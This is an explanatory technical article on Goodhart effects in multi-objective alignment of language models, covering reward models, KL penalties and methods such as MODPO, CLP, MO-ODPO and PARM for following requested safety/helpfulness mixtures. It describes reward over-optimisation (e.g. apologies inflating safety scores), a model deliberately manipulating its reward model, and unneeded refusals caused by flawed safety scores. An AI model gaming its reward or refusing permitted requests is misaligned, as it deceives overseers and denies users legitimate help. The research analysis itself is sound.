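# Goodhart effects in language models asked for a mixture of safety and helpfulness

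## Proxy rewards, preference weights and Goodhart's law

Goodhart effects in language models are losses of quality that occur when training raises an imperfect score instead of the quality itself. They take a particular form when developers train a single model to follow whatever mixture of safety and helpfulness a user or deploying company requests, such as 70% safety and 30% helpfulness. Other models, which imitate human judgement and make errors, score the answers for each quality, and training raises a blend of the two scores. This can lower real safety or real helpfulness, sometimes because the two conflict and sometimes because the scores are wrong.

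Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The model can refuse, it can name the products to keep apart and explain what to do after breathing fumes, or it can answer in full, with quantities and an estimate of how fast the gas fills a closed room. A user who has asked for "80% harmless, 20% helpful" probably expects the second reply, since anyone who wanted refusals would have left out the 20%. But the percentages are weights on two scores, not proportions of the reply's text, so what the user gets depends on how those scores behave.

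### From pairwise judgements to a reward

Developers usually collect human judgements as comparisons: an annotator reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices they train a reward model, a model that gives a response a score for one quality. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write as

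$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. The left side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. Only gaps between answers to the same prompt enter the formula, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt would leave the fit unchanged. (This will matter for a correlation below.)

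The score is therefore a prediction of what annotators would pick. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that captures the quality only in part. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that their reward models' predicted probabilities matched annotators' choices well on answers like those in the training data. But on a test question about American presidential elections, the same models scored a fluent answer with subtle errors far above an honest admission of ignorance.

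Reinforcement learning then uses the score as its reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process would move the model towards any text that scores well, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie), so that training maximises the average of

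$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its starting version and $\beta$ sets the price. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs about 2.3β. Zhou and colleagues describe the penalty as crucial for keeping answers varied and for avoiding over-optimisation, the stage at which a rising score goes with worsening text. The penalty limits how far the model moves. It does nothing to correct a reward model that points the wrong way.

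### Preference weights and the Pareto front

Preference weights combine the scores from a safety reward model and a helpfulness reward model into the single reward that training needs. The weights, $w_s$ for safety and $w_h$ for helpfulness, are non-negative and sum to one, and a mixture is one setting of them. The blended reward is $w_s r_s + w_h r_h$, where $r_s$ and $r_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores. A request for 80% harmless and 20% helpful means $w_s = 0.8$ and $w_h = 0.2$.

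Suppose that the scores for the cleaning-products question run from 0 to 1 and, for now, that they are exactly right:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Blend at 80/20 | Blend at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Careful answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Full answer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

With 80% of the weight on safety and 20% on helpfulness, the careful answer has the highest blended score, as the user expected. At 90/10 the refusal scores higher. A user who put most of the weight on helpfulness would get the full answer. None of the three beats another on both qualities, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no quality can rise without another falling. An answer with 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness would lie inside the front, because the careful answer scores higher on both.

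The same idea applies to whole models. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PARM* that when the qualities conflict, there is a set of Pareto-optimal models, each with its own trade-off, rather than a single best one. Zhou and colleagues train a separate language model for each setting of the weights. A single preference-conditioned model covers the whole range of settings because it takes the weights as an input.

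### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation of the measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it. Which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If the gap is occasionally enormous (a long-tailed distribution), heavy optimisation tends to find those cases and the goal can suffer.

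*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a helpfulness score equals true helpfulness plus random error, the highest-scoring of a hundred answers is likely to be helpful, but the error is also likely to have raised its score, so the score overstates its helpfulness. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest variant because, as Garrabrant notes in the 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice available when noise is the only problem.

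Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike any the proxy was fitted to. Among ordinary answers, those with a warning may well be safer on average, and a safety score fitted to them could then be highest for a reply that consists only of warnings. The KL penalty partly prevents this by keeping the model near the kind of text on which the score was accurate.

In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated in the data, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, refusals often open with an apology, so a safety reward model that has learned to reward apologies will give higher scores to harmful instructions that begin with "I'm sorry". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case for general quality, in which informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model rewards length and training produces longer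 answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a supplier whose contract depends on a safety score has reason to tune its model to the scorer's quirks. The language model itself could also be the second party if it could deliberately manipulate its reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating its results to stronger models.

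### Genuine trade-offs and Goodhart losses

Moving from 80/20 to 90/10 in the table replaces the careful answer with a refusal. The user loses 0.6 of helpfulness and gains only 0.1 of safety, but the scores are exact and the refusal scores higher overall under the new weights. This loss of helpfulness is a trade-off that would remain even if every proxy were perfect.

Suppose the mixture stays at 80/20, but the safety reward model wrongly marks down any answer that mentions toxic gas. The careful answer gets 0.8 for safety when it deserves 0.9, so its blended score drops to 0.78. The refusal still scores 0.82, so training moves the model towards refusing. Helpfulness falls from 0.7 to 0.1, as before, but this time nobody asked for that change. By the accurate scores, the user's own blend has fallen from 0.86 to 0.82. This is a Goodhart loss, a loss on a real quality caused by optimising a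 flawed proxy, and a better reward model would have prevented it.

Researchers usually plot such results with one score on each axis, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart. In both, the model moves from the careful answer to the refusal, the safety score rises and the helpfulness score falls. If anything, the flawed case looks like the better trade-off, because the safety score appears to gain 0.2 instead of 0.1. Other flaws don't show on the chart. If an opening apology raises the full answer's safety score from 0.3 to 0.95, its blended score becomes 0.96, the highest of the three. Both scores are then close to their maximum, even though real safety has fallen sharply.

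Telling the cases apart takes information from outside the scores used in training. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimising one proxy and measuring the true value with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. Such independence is difficult to achieve. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains on a public preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and takes its main measurements from reward models fitted to the training portion of the same dataset. If the annotators shared a blind spot, it could affect both the training and the measurement. The study also reports ratings from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and the toxicity classifier Perspective API, which offer some check but have errors of their own.

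### What annotators judged

Much of this research draws on a few public datasets, and the instructions that their annotators received decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean in the results. (Harmlessness is the name that most datasets give to the safety score.)

HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues, covers helpfulness and safety in separate conversations, so no pair of replies is labelled for both. In one set, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The first two batches contain about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones. The researchers mostly left the definitions to the workers' intuition. When they later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time,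 compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or safety did much worse than chance on the other. The two qualities conflict on hostile requests, where the reply that a helpfulness scorer ranks higher tends to be the harmful one. But reward models trained on both sets of judgements learned to score both qualities, and larger models did better on both. A model that helps with an essay and declines to plan a bank robbery satisfies both groups of annotators. The conflict is confined to particular prompts, and part of the apparent conflict came from training on too narrow a set of judgements.

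*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings for the same answers. The prompts came largely from red-teaming data and the answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. The helpfulness ranking ignored harm, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would count as helpful. The full release contains 361,903 comparisons for each quality. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of the harmlessness rankings, so a reward model trained on these rankings learns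 from quite noisy data.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safe RLHF* that their group labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately because workers who had to give one overall verdict were confused by the tension between the two. Their example is a question about how to become a serial killer, where the refusal wins on harmlessness and the complete, well-organised reply wins on helpfulness. That conflict depends on the definition of helpfulness, and it disappears if assisting a would-be murderer counts as no help to anyone. The harmlessness label also has a gap, since an empty or evasive reply carries no risk and passes as safe. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) ran an automatic classifier over the harmless part of BeaverTails, and the classifier flagged 19% of the outputs as unhelpful.

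Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, extended the approach to 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference comparisons, with 19 harm categories, three levels of severity, and AI assistance for the human annotators. They collected the two separate rankings and also a single overall preference, for which annotators weighed the qualities themselves. Models trained on the separate rankings did better. For one starting model, Alpaca2-7B, the version trained on overall preferences beat the original in 84.3% of comparisons on helpfulness and 88.6% on harmlessness, while the version trained on separate rankings beat it in 87.4% and 94.0%. The training algorithm also changed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the labels alone. But because both qualities improved, the version trained on overall preferences could not have been on the Pareto front.

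### A negative correlation and its meaning

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, NAACL 2025) reports a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, with a Spearman correlation of −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF, the paper's name for data from the BeaverTails project. Spearman's coefficient compares rank orders, with −1 for perfectly opposed rankings and 0 for no monotonic relationship. Both correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.01).

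These figures are correlations between scores from reward models, so they don't directly measure human judgements in the two datasets. Fu and colleagues had Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, generate answers, and reward models scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. The HH-RLHF reward models had accuracies of 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.74 for harmlessness, and the SafeRLHF ones 0.78 and 0.74, so they got roughly one comparison in four wrong. If the same feature of a text, such as the opening of a refusal, pushed one score up and the other down by more than it should, the measured correlation would be too strong.

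The choice of prompts also affects the correlations, because each one pools answers to many different questions, while Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences in reward between answers to the same question. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between prompts rather than a choice the model faced on any single prompt. In SafeRLHF, the labelling rules also contribute to the correlation, because annotators had to count harmful detail as helpful.

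Fu and colleagues claim only a "potential trade-off", and their later experiments support that caution. They raised Phi-2's scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at once by steering it with contrasting prompts. Phi-2's ordinary answers were therefore inside the Pareto front, as measured by these reward models, and a correlation among such answers does not show how much of one quality a model must give up to gain more of another at the front. Estimating that would require sampling many answers to the same prompt, selecting the best on each quality, and scoring them with judges that were not involved in the training.

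## How one model is trained to follow a requested mixture

The most direct way to offer a choice of mixtures is to train a separate model for each. The developer fixes the weights at, say, 70% safety and 30% helpfulness, runs reinforcement learning on the blended reward with a KL penalty, saves the model, and repeats the process for the next setting. Each model is trained on exactly the mixture it will be used for, so researchers use this procedure as the reference for methods that need less compute. Its drawback is the amount of compute required. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) covered harmlessness and helpfulness in steps of ten percentage points with LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The eleven runs took 101.94 GPU hours, compared with 8.95 for MAESTRO, the paper's own single conditioned model. Adding a third quality at the same spacing would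 raise the number of settings from 11 to 66. A user who wants 75/25 would still have to accept a model trained on a neighbouring mixture or wait for another run.

### The MODPO loss

Zhou and colleagues made each run cheaper without reducing the number of runs. Their method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on annotators' comparisons without a reinforcement-learning stage. DPO relies on an identity. If a model maximises a reward $r$ minus the KL penalty, then

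$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z$ depends only on the prompt. The model's own probabilities therefore reveal the reward, up to a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. MODPO puts the blended reward on the left, solves for the helpfulness score, and inserts the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. With helpfulness comparisons as the training data and a safety reward model prepared beforehand, the loss is

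$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_h}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right) - \frac{w_s}{w_h}\big(r_s(x,y_+) - r_s(x,y_-)\big)\right)\right]$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that annotators found more helpful and $y_-$ the other one.

The last term is the margin, which brings safety into a loss that otherwise depends only on helpfulness judgements. In the cleaning-products example, the full answer is more helpful than the careful one but scores 0.3 for safety against 0.9. At 80/20 the margin is 4 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −2.4. Subtracting it adds 2.4 inside the sigmoid, so the loss is small even before the model moves towards the full answer. Suppose three annotators in four find the full answer more helpful. With β at 0.1, the loss reaches its minimum when the odds of the full answer against the careful one have fallen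 by a factor of about 13. Without the margin, the same judgements would have raised those odds. When the more helpful answer is also the safer one, the margin is positive, and the model has to separate the two by more than it would if trained on the helpfulness judgements alone.

Zhou and colleagues show that this loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the blended reward, and they report that it takes a third of the computation. The equivalence assumes exact safety scores, but in practice the scores come from a trained reward model. The margin multiplies any error in the safety gap by $w_s/w_h$, which is 4 at 80/20 and 9 at 90/10.

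### One training step of a conditioned model

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, trained one model for all settings together. Their method, CLP, repeats a short cycle, 30,000 times in the main experiments:

1. Draw a prompt and a random setting of the weights.
2. Set the model to those weights and let it write an answer.
3. Score the answer on each quality with fixed reward models.
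4. Blend the scores with the same weights and subtract the KL penalty.
5. Make the answer more probable if the result is better than expected, and less probable if it is worse.

For safety and helpfulness, the fourth step computes

$$(1-\alpha)(w_s r_s + w_h r_h) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where α, 0.01 in most of the experiments, sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Suppose the cycle draws the cleaning-products question with weights of 80/20 and the model writes the careful answer, which has a blended score of 0.86. If the KL divergence is 5, the penalty takes off 0.05 and the reward comes to about 0.80. A second network predicts what the model would normally score on each quality, and the algorithm blends those predictions with the same weights. If the prediction was 0.70, the careful answer becomes more probable at 80/20.

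A later cycle might pair the same question with weights of 30/70. The careful answer now has a blended reward of 0.76 and the full answer 0.79, so training favours the full answer. Since the same text gets different rewards under different weights, the model can do well across cycles only by making its answers depend on the weights.

The meaning of a requested weight, such as "50% factual", also depends on the scales of the scores. Wang and colleagues scored summaries for factual consistency, which ran from about −7 to 0, and for quality, which ran from −1.6 to 2. In an equal blend of the raw scores, factual consistency would have accounted for about two thirds of the total range, so they rescaled each score to run from roughly 0 to 1.

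### Weights written into the prompt

One way to give the model the weights in the second step of the cycle is to write them into the prompt as text. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a number after "Helpfulness" and another after "Harmlessness". In its method, MO-ODPO, the model writes two answers to that prompt, each answer's scores are combined into one, and a DPO update favours the answer with the higher combined score. The reward models receive the user's original prompt without the weights, so they score an answer the same way whatever mixture the user requested.

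MO-ODPO trains on intermediate mixtures, but it rounds the weights to one decimal place, so a model asked for 75/25 has to interpolate between weights used in training. The update also ignores how far apart the two answers' scores are. In the cleaning-products example at 90/10, the refusal scores 0.91 and the careful answer 0.88. A reward model could easily produce a gap this small by mistake, but the update treats it the same as a gap of 0.5.

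Putting the weights in the prompt needs no extra parameters, and requests with different weights can share one model. But the model may learn to ignore the weights. When Wang and colleagues tested prompt conditioning against CLP, they repeated each number five times to make the model attend to it. The prompt-conditioned model still needed 60,000 steps to show steerability, meaning that its answers changed appreciably and reliably with the weights, while the most steerable versions of CLP needed 10,000. The prompt had almost no effect on a model with 60 million parameters but much more on one with 770 million, so small model size may partly explain the weakness. Gupta and colleagues, using versions of Google's PaLM 2, obtained outcomes spaced fairly evenly across the range, though they caution that weights in a prompt guide the outcome without guaranteeing it.

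The paper's examples include a user who asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. Asked to be 80% helpful and 20% harmless, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, given the same instruction in its prompt, began to explain how to write a fake résumé. This is a single exchange, but it illustrates that how a model responds to the numbers in a prompt depends on its training.

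Other designs include the weights in the input, but not as ordinary text. *COS-DPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, turns them into a mask on a learned prefix. Lee and colleagues describe MOC as using special tokens.

### Target scores are a different request

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context put desired scores in the prompt instead of weights. Lee and colleagues report that both methods fine-tune a model on answers labelled with their reward scores, so that a user can later request the scores they want. Gupta and colleagues explain that Rewards-in-Context adds further rounds in which the model generates new answers and is trained on those that score well enough. Both methods train the model to imitate answers that had certain scores, rather than to maximise a blended reward at the requested mixture. The developer assumes that requesting those scores will produce answers that earn them.

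Weights set how much safety counts relative to helpfulness, while target scores set the level of each quality the answer should have. At weights of 80/20, one point of safety counts as much as four points of helpfulness, and the model should give the answer with the best weighted total. Suppose a user wants a recipe converted to metric units, and the best answer scores 1.0 on both qualities. That answer has the best total whatever the weights are. Targets of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness would instead describe a nearly useless answer with something slightly unsafe in it. Targets can also be unattainable. In the cleaning-products example, no answer scores 1.0 on both qualities, but there is always a best available answer for any given weights.

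A system that takes targets therefore needs a rule for converting a user's weights into them. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the rule in Rewards-in-Context. With $M$ qualities, the rule sets a quality's target to the highest score in the dataset if its weight is above $1/M$, and varies the target only for smaller weights. For safety and helpfulness the threshold is 50%, so requests for 60%, 80% and 95% safety all have the same safety target and differ only in the target for helpfulness. With three qualities, weights of 45/35/20 and 35/45/20 both put the first two targets at their maximum, so the user's preference between those two qualities is lost. Gu and colleagues add that high scores are scarce in HH-RLHF, so a model trained on it has few examples of the scores that this rule most often sets as targets.

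ParetoHqD treats a mixture as a direction. It draws a line from the ideal point, where every score is at its maximum, and chooses training answers close to that line. If scores run from 0 to 1, helpfulness falls four times as fast as safety along the line for 80% safety and 20% helpfulness. The careful answer in the cleaning-products example lies almost on this line. The careful answer is also closer to the 90/10 line than the refusal is, although the refusal has the higher weighted sum. The same percentages can therefore select different answers depending on whether a system uses them as weights or as a direction. ParetoHqD also fine-tunes a separate model for each mixture, so it lacks the efficiency of a single conditioned model.

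### Weights in the parameters

CLP can work without any mention of the weights in the prompt. It keeps a copy of some or all of the model's parameters for each quality and averages the copies:

$$\theta(w) = w_s\,\theta_s + w_h\,\theta_h$$

At 80/20, the averaged model is 80% safety copy and 20% helpfulness copy. During training, the averaged model writes the answer and receives the reward, and the update then changes each copy in proportion to its share of the average. CLP therefore optimises intermediate mixtures directly. Duplicating only the attention layers, which control how the model relates the words of a text to one another, worked nearly as well as duplicating everything and added about a fifth as much memory. Averaging happens once per setting, and the model then runs at its normal speed. Gupta and colleagues object that a service with a different setting for every query would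 have to repeat the averaging each time.

Rewarded Soups, which predates CLP, uses the same formula but trains only two models, one to maximise safety and the other to maximise helpfulness. The developer averages the finished models when a request arrives, so no training takes place at 80/20. The method relies on linear mode connectivity, the empirical regularity that models fine-tuned from the same starting point often still work when their parameters are averaged. The averaged model may work without being the best model for the requested mixture.

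Panacea builds the preference weights into low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves a model's large matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two thin ones. Panacea inserts the preference weights between the thin matrices, where each weight scales its own component. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method maximises the average blended reward over a fixed distribution of mixtures, so it also trains on intermediate mixtures.

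### Weights applied while the answer is written

Multi-objective decoding also starts from separately trained models, but it combines their predictions instead of their parameters. At each word, or more exactly each token, every model proposes probabilities for what comes next, and the method blends the proposals using the requested weights. This has a better theoretical basis than averaging parameters. If $\pi_s$ and $\pi_h$ exactly maximise their own rewards, with the same starting model and the same KL penalty, then the best model for the blend is

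$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_s(y \mid x)^{w_s}\;\pi_h(y \mid x)^{w_h}$$

Suppose the three answers to the cleaning-products question start out equally probable and β is 0.1. The safety model then refuses 73% of the time, and the helpfulness model gives the full answer 95% of the time. Combined at 80/20, they give the careful answer 59% of the time, although neither model favours it. The formula can recover this compromise because each model has kept accurate odds for answers it seldom gives.

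Imperfect training can remove those odds. If each model had learned to give only its top answer, the careful answer would have zero probability in both, and no combination of the two could restore it. Wang and colleagues prove that the error bound for such mixtures grows as the two models' probabilities diverge, and can become infinite. In a toy problem of this kind, they found that Rewarded Soups missed the compromise while CLP learned it. The formula also applies to whole answers, so blending one token at a time only approximates it. Every model has to run for every token, so the method takes more compute than running a single model.

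Lin and colleagues leave the main model unchanged and train a smaller one, PARM, to steer it. PARM takes the mixture weights as input through a version of LoRA, where they generate a small, full matrix between the two thin ones. At each token, the system multiplies the main model's probabilities by PARM's probabilities raised to a power that sets how strongly PARM steers. A PARM with seven billion parameters could guide a main model with 65 billion. Only PARM trains on intermediate mixtures, so the developer assumes that its guidance will suit the main model.

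In their safety experiment, Lin and colleagues compared PARM with Rewarded Soups and GenARM, which trains one steering model per quality and combines them on request. They tested eleven mixtures and averaged the blended scores. PARM reached 2.59, Rewarded Soups 1.40 and GenARM 0.80. Yet GenARM's outcomes covered a larger area of the score chart than those of Rewarded Soups (99.34 against 69.79). GenARM could produce good combinations of safety and helpfulness, but often not the combination requested. When PARM was conditioned using Panacea's arrangement of the weights, its average fell to 1.62. The training data and the reward models used for scoring came from the same research group, so these figures don't rule out an error common to both.

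PARM and COS-DPO also differ from CLP in what they blend. CLP blends an answer's scores, while PARM and COS-DPO blend two losses, one for predicting the safety judgements and one for predicting the helpfulness judgements. Suppose a dangerous answer beats a safe one by 1 point on helpfulness and loses by 6 on safety. Blending the scores equally gives a gap of −2.5, which corresponds to preferring the dangerous answer 8% of the time. Blending the losses equally instead averages how often annotators would pick the dangerous answer, which is 73% for helpfulness and 0.2% for safety, giving 37%. Once nearly every annotator agrees that an answer is unsafe, making it more dangerous barely changes a blended loss.

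### Which mixtures the model practises on

Every conditioned model trains on an average over sampled mixtures, so the developer has to choose how often to sample each one. Real models share parameters across mixtures and train for a limited time, so a user whose mixture was rarely sampled may get a worse answer than the same model could have learned to give. With unlimited capacity and training time, the choice would hardly matter as long as every mixture had some chance of being sampled, because the model could learn the best behaviour for each separately. The loss from rare sampling isn't a Goodhart loss, since it can occur with perfectly accurate scores.

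Training usually draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its concentration parameter controls how even the splits tend to be. With two qualities and a concentration of 1, all splits are equally likely, and one quality gets at least 90% of the weight in 20% of draws. A concentration of 0.5 raises that share to 41%. A concentration of 5 lowers it to about 0.2%, so training rarely includes a request such as 95/5.

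Gupta and colleagues tuned the concentration separately for each task, choosing 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for summarisation. Low concentrations on HH-RLHF produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, while high concentrations on summarisation produced answers clustered around a single trade-off, whatever weights the user requested. Wang and colleagues found that prompt conditioning was sensitive to this choice, but CLP behaved much the same at 0.3 and 1.0. This is probably because averaging parameters makes the weights affect the model from the start, whereas a prompt-conditioned model has to learn from the sampled weights to respond to them.

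A setting that works for one pair of qualities may not work for another. Lee and colleagues report that a concentration of 5 for the distribution of training mixtures was adequate for harmlessness and helpfulness. The same value collapsed the range of outcomes for humour and helpfulness, and lowering it to 0.5 restored the range. MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution during training so that the mixtures on which the current model scores worst are drawn more often.

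## How a weighted sum gives up one score for another

A conditioned model trained on every mixture learns, at best, to give the answers with the highest blended reward, which can be far from what the user meant by the mixture. We can isolate how much of this problem comes from blending by assuming that the two scores measure safety and helpfulness without error.

Suppose a user asks how to get through a locked front door without the key. The model can refuse, give a careful answer that explains what a locksmith does and what proof of residence to have ready, or give a full answer with instructions for picking the lock. The (safety, helpfulness) scores are (1, 0) for the refusal, (0.6, 0.6) for the careful answer and (0, 1) for the full answer.

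The refusal's blended reward is $w_s$, the full answer's is $1 - w_s$, and the careful answer's is 0.6 whatever the weights are, so the careful answer wins when $w_s$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A user who raises the safety weight from 45% to 55% sees no change. A user who raises it from 59% to 61% gets a refusal, which gains 0.4 in safety and loses all 0.6 of the helpfulness. If the scores are exact, this is a real trade-off, but it happens all at once, which a user may not expect from a change of two percentage points.

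Lee and colleagues report a similar sequence of answers from MAESTRO, their conditioned model. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it listed deer, ducks and other game when all the weight was on helpfulness. With the weight split equally, it gave much the same list and added advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused to answer.

### A moderate answer that no weight selects

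If the careful answer's scores drop to (0.45, 0.45), perhaps because its advice is vaguer, its blended reward is 0.45 whatever the weights. The better of the other two answers always has a blended reward of at least 0.5, so the careful answer never ranks first.

With 50/50 weights, the refusal and the full answer tie, and a model that picks between them at random with equal odds averages 0.5 on both safety and helpfulness. Those averages are higher than the careful answer's scores, but no single reply scores 0.5 on both. A user who wanted moderate help gets either a refusal or complete instructions, and anyone who wants the instructions can ask again. Three attempts have an 87.5% chance of producing the full answer at least once.

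The KL penalty softens this result. Solving the DPO identity for the model gives the best policy under the penalty, a formula that Lee and colleagues also use:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big((w_s r_s + w_h r_h)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's starting probability grows by a factor that depends on its blended reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds between two answers are their starting odds times $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is the difference in blended reward. If the three answers start out equally probable, the optimum is:

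| Mixture (safety/helpfulness) | β | Refusal | Careful answer (0.45, 0.45) | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| 55/45 | 0.1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 60/40 | 0.1 | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| 50/50 | 0.02 | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| 55/45 | 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

At β = 0.1, the model still gives the careful answer a minority of the time, and the proportions of its responses change gradually with the weights. At β = 0.02, it almost never gives the careful answer, and shifting the weights by five percentage points changes an even split into near-constant refusal. Loosening the penalty to get higher scores therefore also makes the model's behavior change more abruptly with the weights.

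The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the careful answer 90% of the time and split the rest evenly, the careful answer would still appear 85% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 42% at β = 0.02. Keeping moderate answers common depends on the starting model already favouring them, because the blended reward favours some other answer at every weight.

The penalty on a single conditioned model may also be stronger in effect than its β suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that when the model behaves the same way across all mixtures, each score influences that shared behaviour only at its average weight, which is one half when training samples two qualities symmetrically. The same β then restrains the shared behaviour twice as much as it would in a model trained on one quality alone. They found better outcomes after dividing β by the number of qualities, but those runs also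 let the model move further from its starting point, which may explain part of the gain.

### When a weighted sum misses part of the front

Critics often say that weighted sums cannot reach non-convex parts of the Pareto front, where the front dents inwards. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this argument against reinforcement learning on a blended reward in *One Model for All*. Choosing a weight amounts to sliding a straight line outwards across the chart of scores until it touches the last available point. A point inside a dent is never the last one touched. The careful answer at (0.45, 0.45) is in a dent because it lies behind the line that joins the refusal to the full answer.

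The argument holds for a model that must always give the same reply to the same prompt. None of the three options available to such a model here beats another on both scores, so the careful answer is on the Pareto front, but it is not selected under any weighting of the scores.

A model that samples its replies can vary how often it gives each answer, so its average scores can fall anywhere on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). These mixtures fill the dent in the front. An even mixture of the other two answers beats the careful answer on both averages, so the careful answer is no longer on the front. Lee and colleagues note more generally that weighted sums and the Pareto front coincide when a developer can mix policies freely, though weights of zero need some care. They call free mixing an idealisation for any single set of parameters. A service that keeps two models can mix them exactly by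 picking one at random for each request, but one network may not be able to reproduce every such mixture.

If the developer always takes the most probable next token, a model that had learned an even split would give only one kind of reply to a given prompt. It could still mix across prompts by refusing half of the borderline questions and fully answering the rest. Researchers usually plot averages over hundreds of prompts, so a dent at one prompt may not be visible in the chart.

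The objection to weighted sums is therefore weaker than it sounds if only average scores matter, but it still applies to a user who cares about each reply. That user may prefer the careful answer to a random choice between the extremes, and a weighted sum of the two scores can't express this preference. Some other combining rules can, because they count a low score on either quality more heavily.

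### One score can take over without a dent

He and colleagues tested linear blending on a small simulated task called fishwood, in which a fisherman spends each step either fishing or gathering wood. Each attempt succeeds half the time, and each fish or piece of wood adds one to its own score. An episode has 200 steps, so the expected numbers of fish and pieces of wood always sum to 100, and the Pareto front is a straight line.

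They trained a separate policy on the blended reward for each of nine settings, from 10% wood and 90% fish to 90% wood and 10% fish. The policies did not follow the settings consistently, and one of the two scores tended to dominate because the blended reward can favor pursuing one resource alone. At 60% wood and 40% fish, spending all the time on wood earns a blended reward of 60, while dividing the time 60/40 earns only 52, so gathering only wood is the correct solution to the training problem. At 50/50, every division of time earns 50, so the blended reward does not favor an even split.

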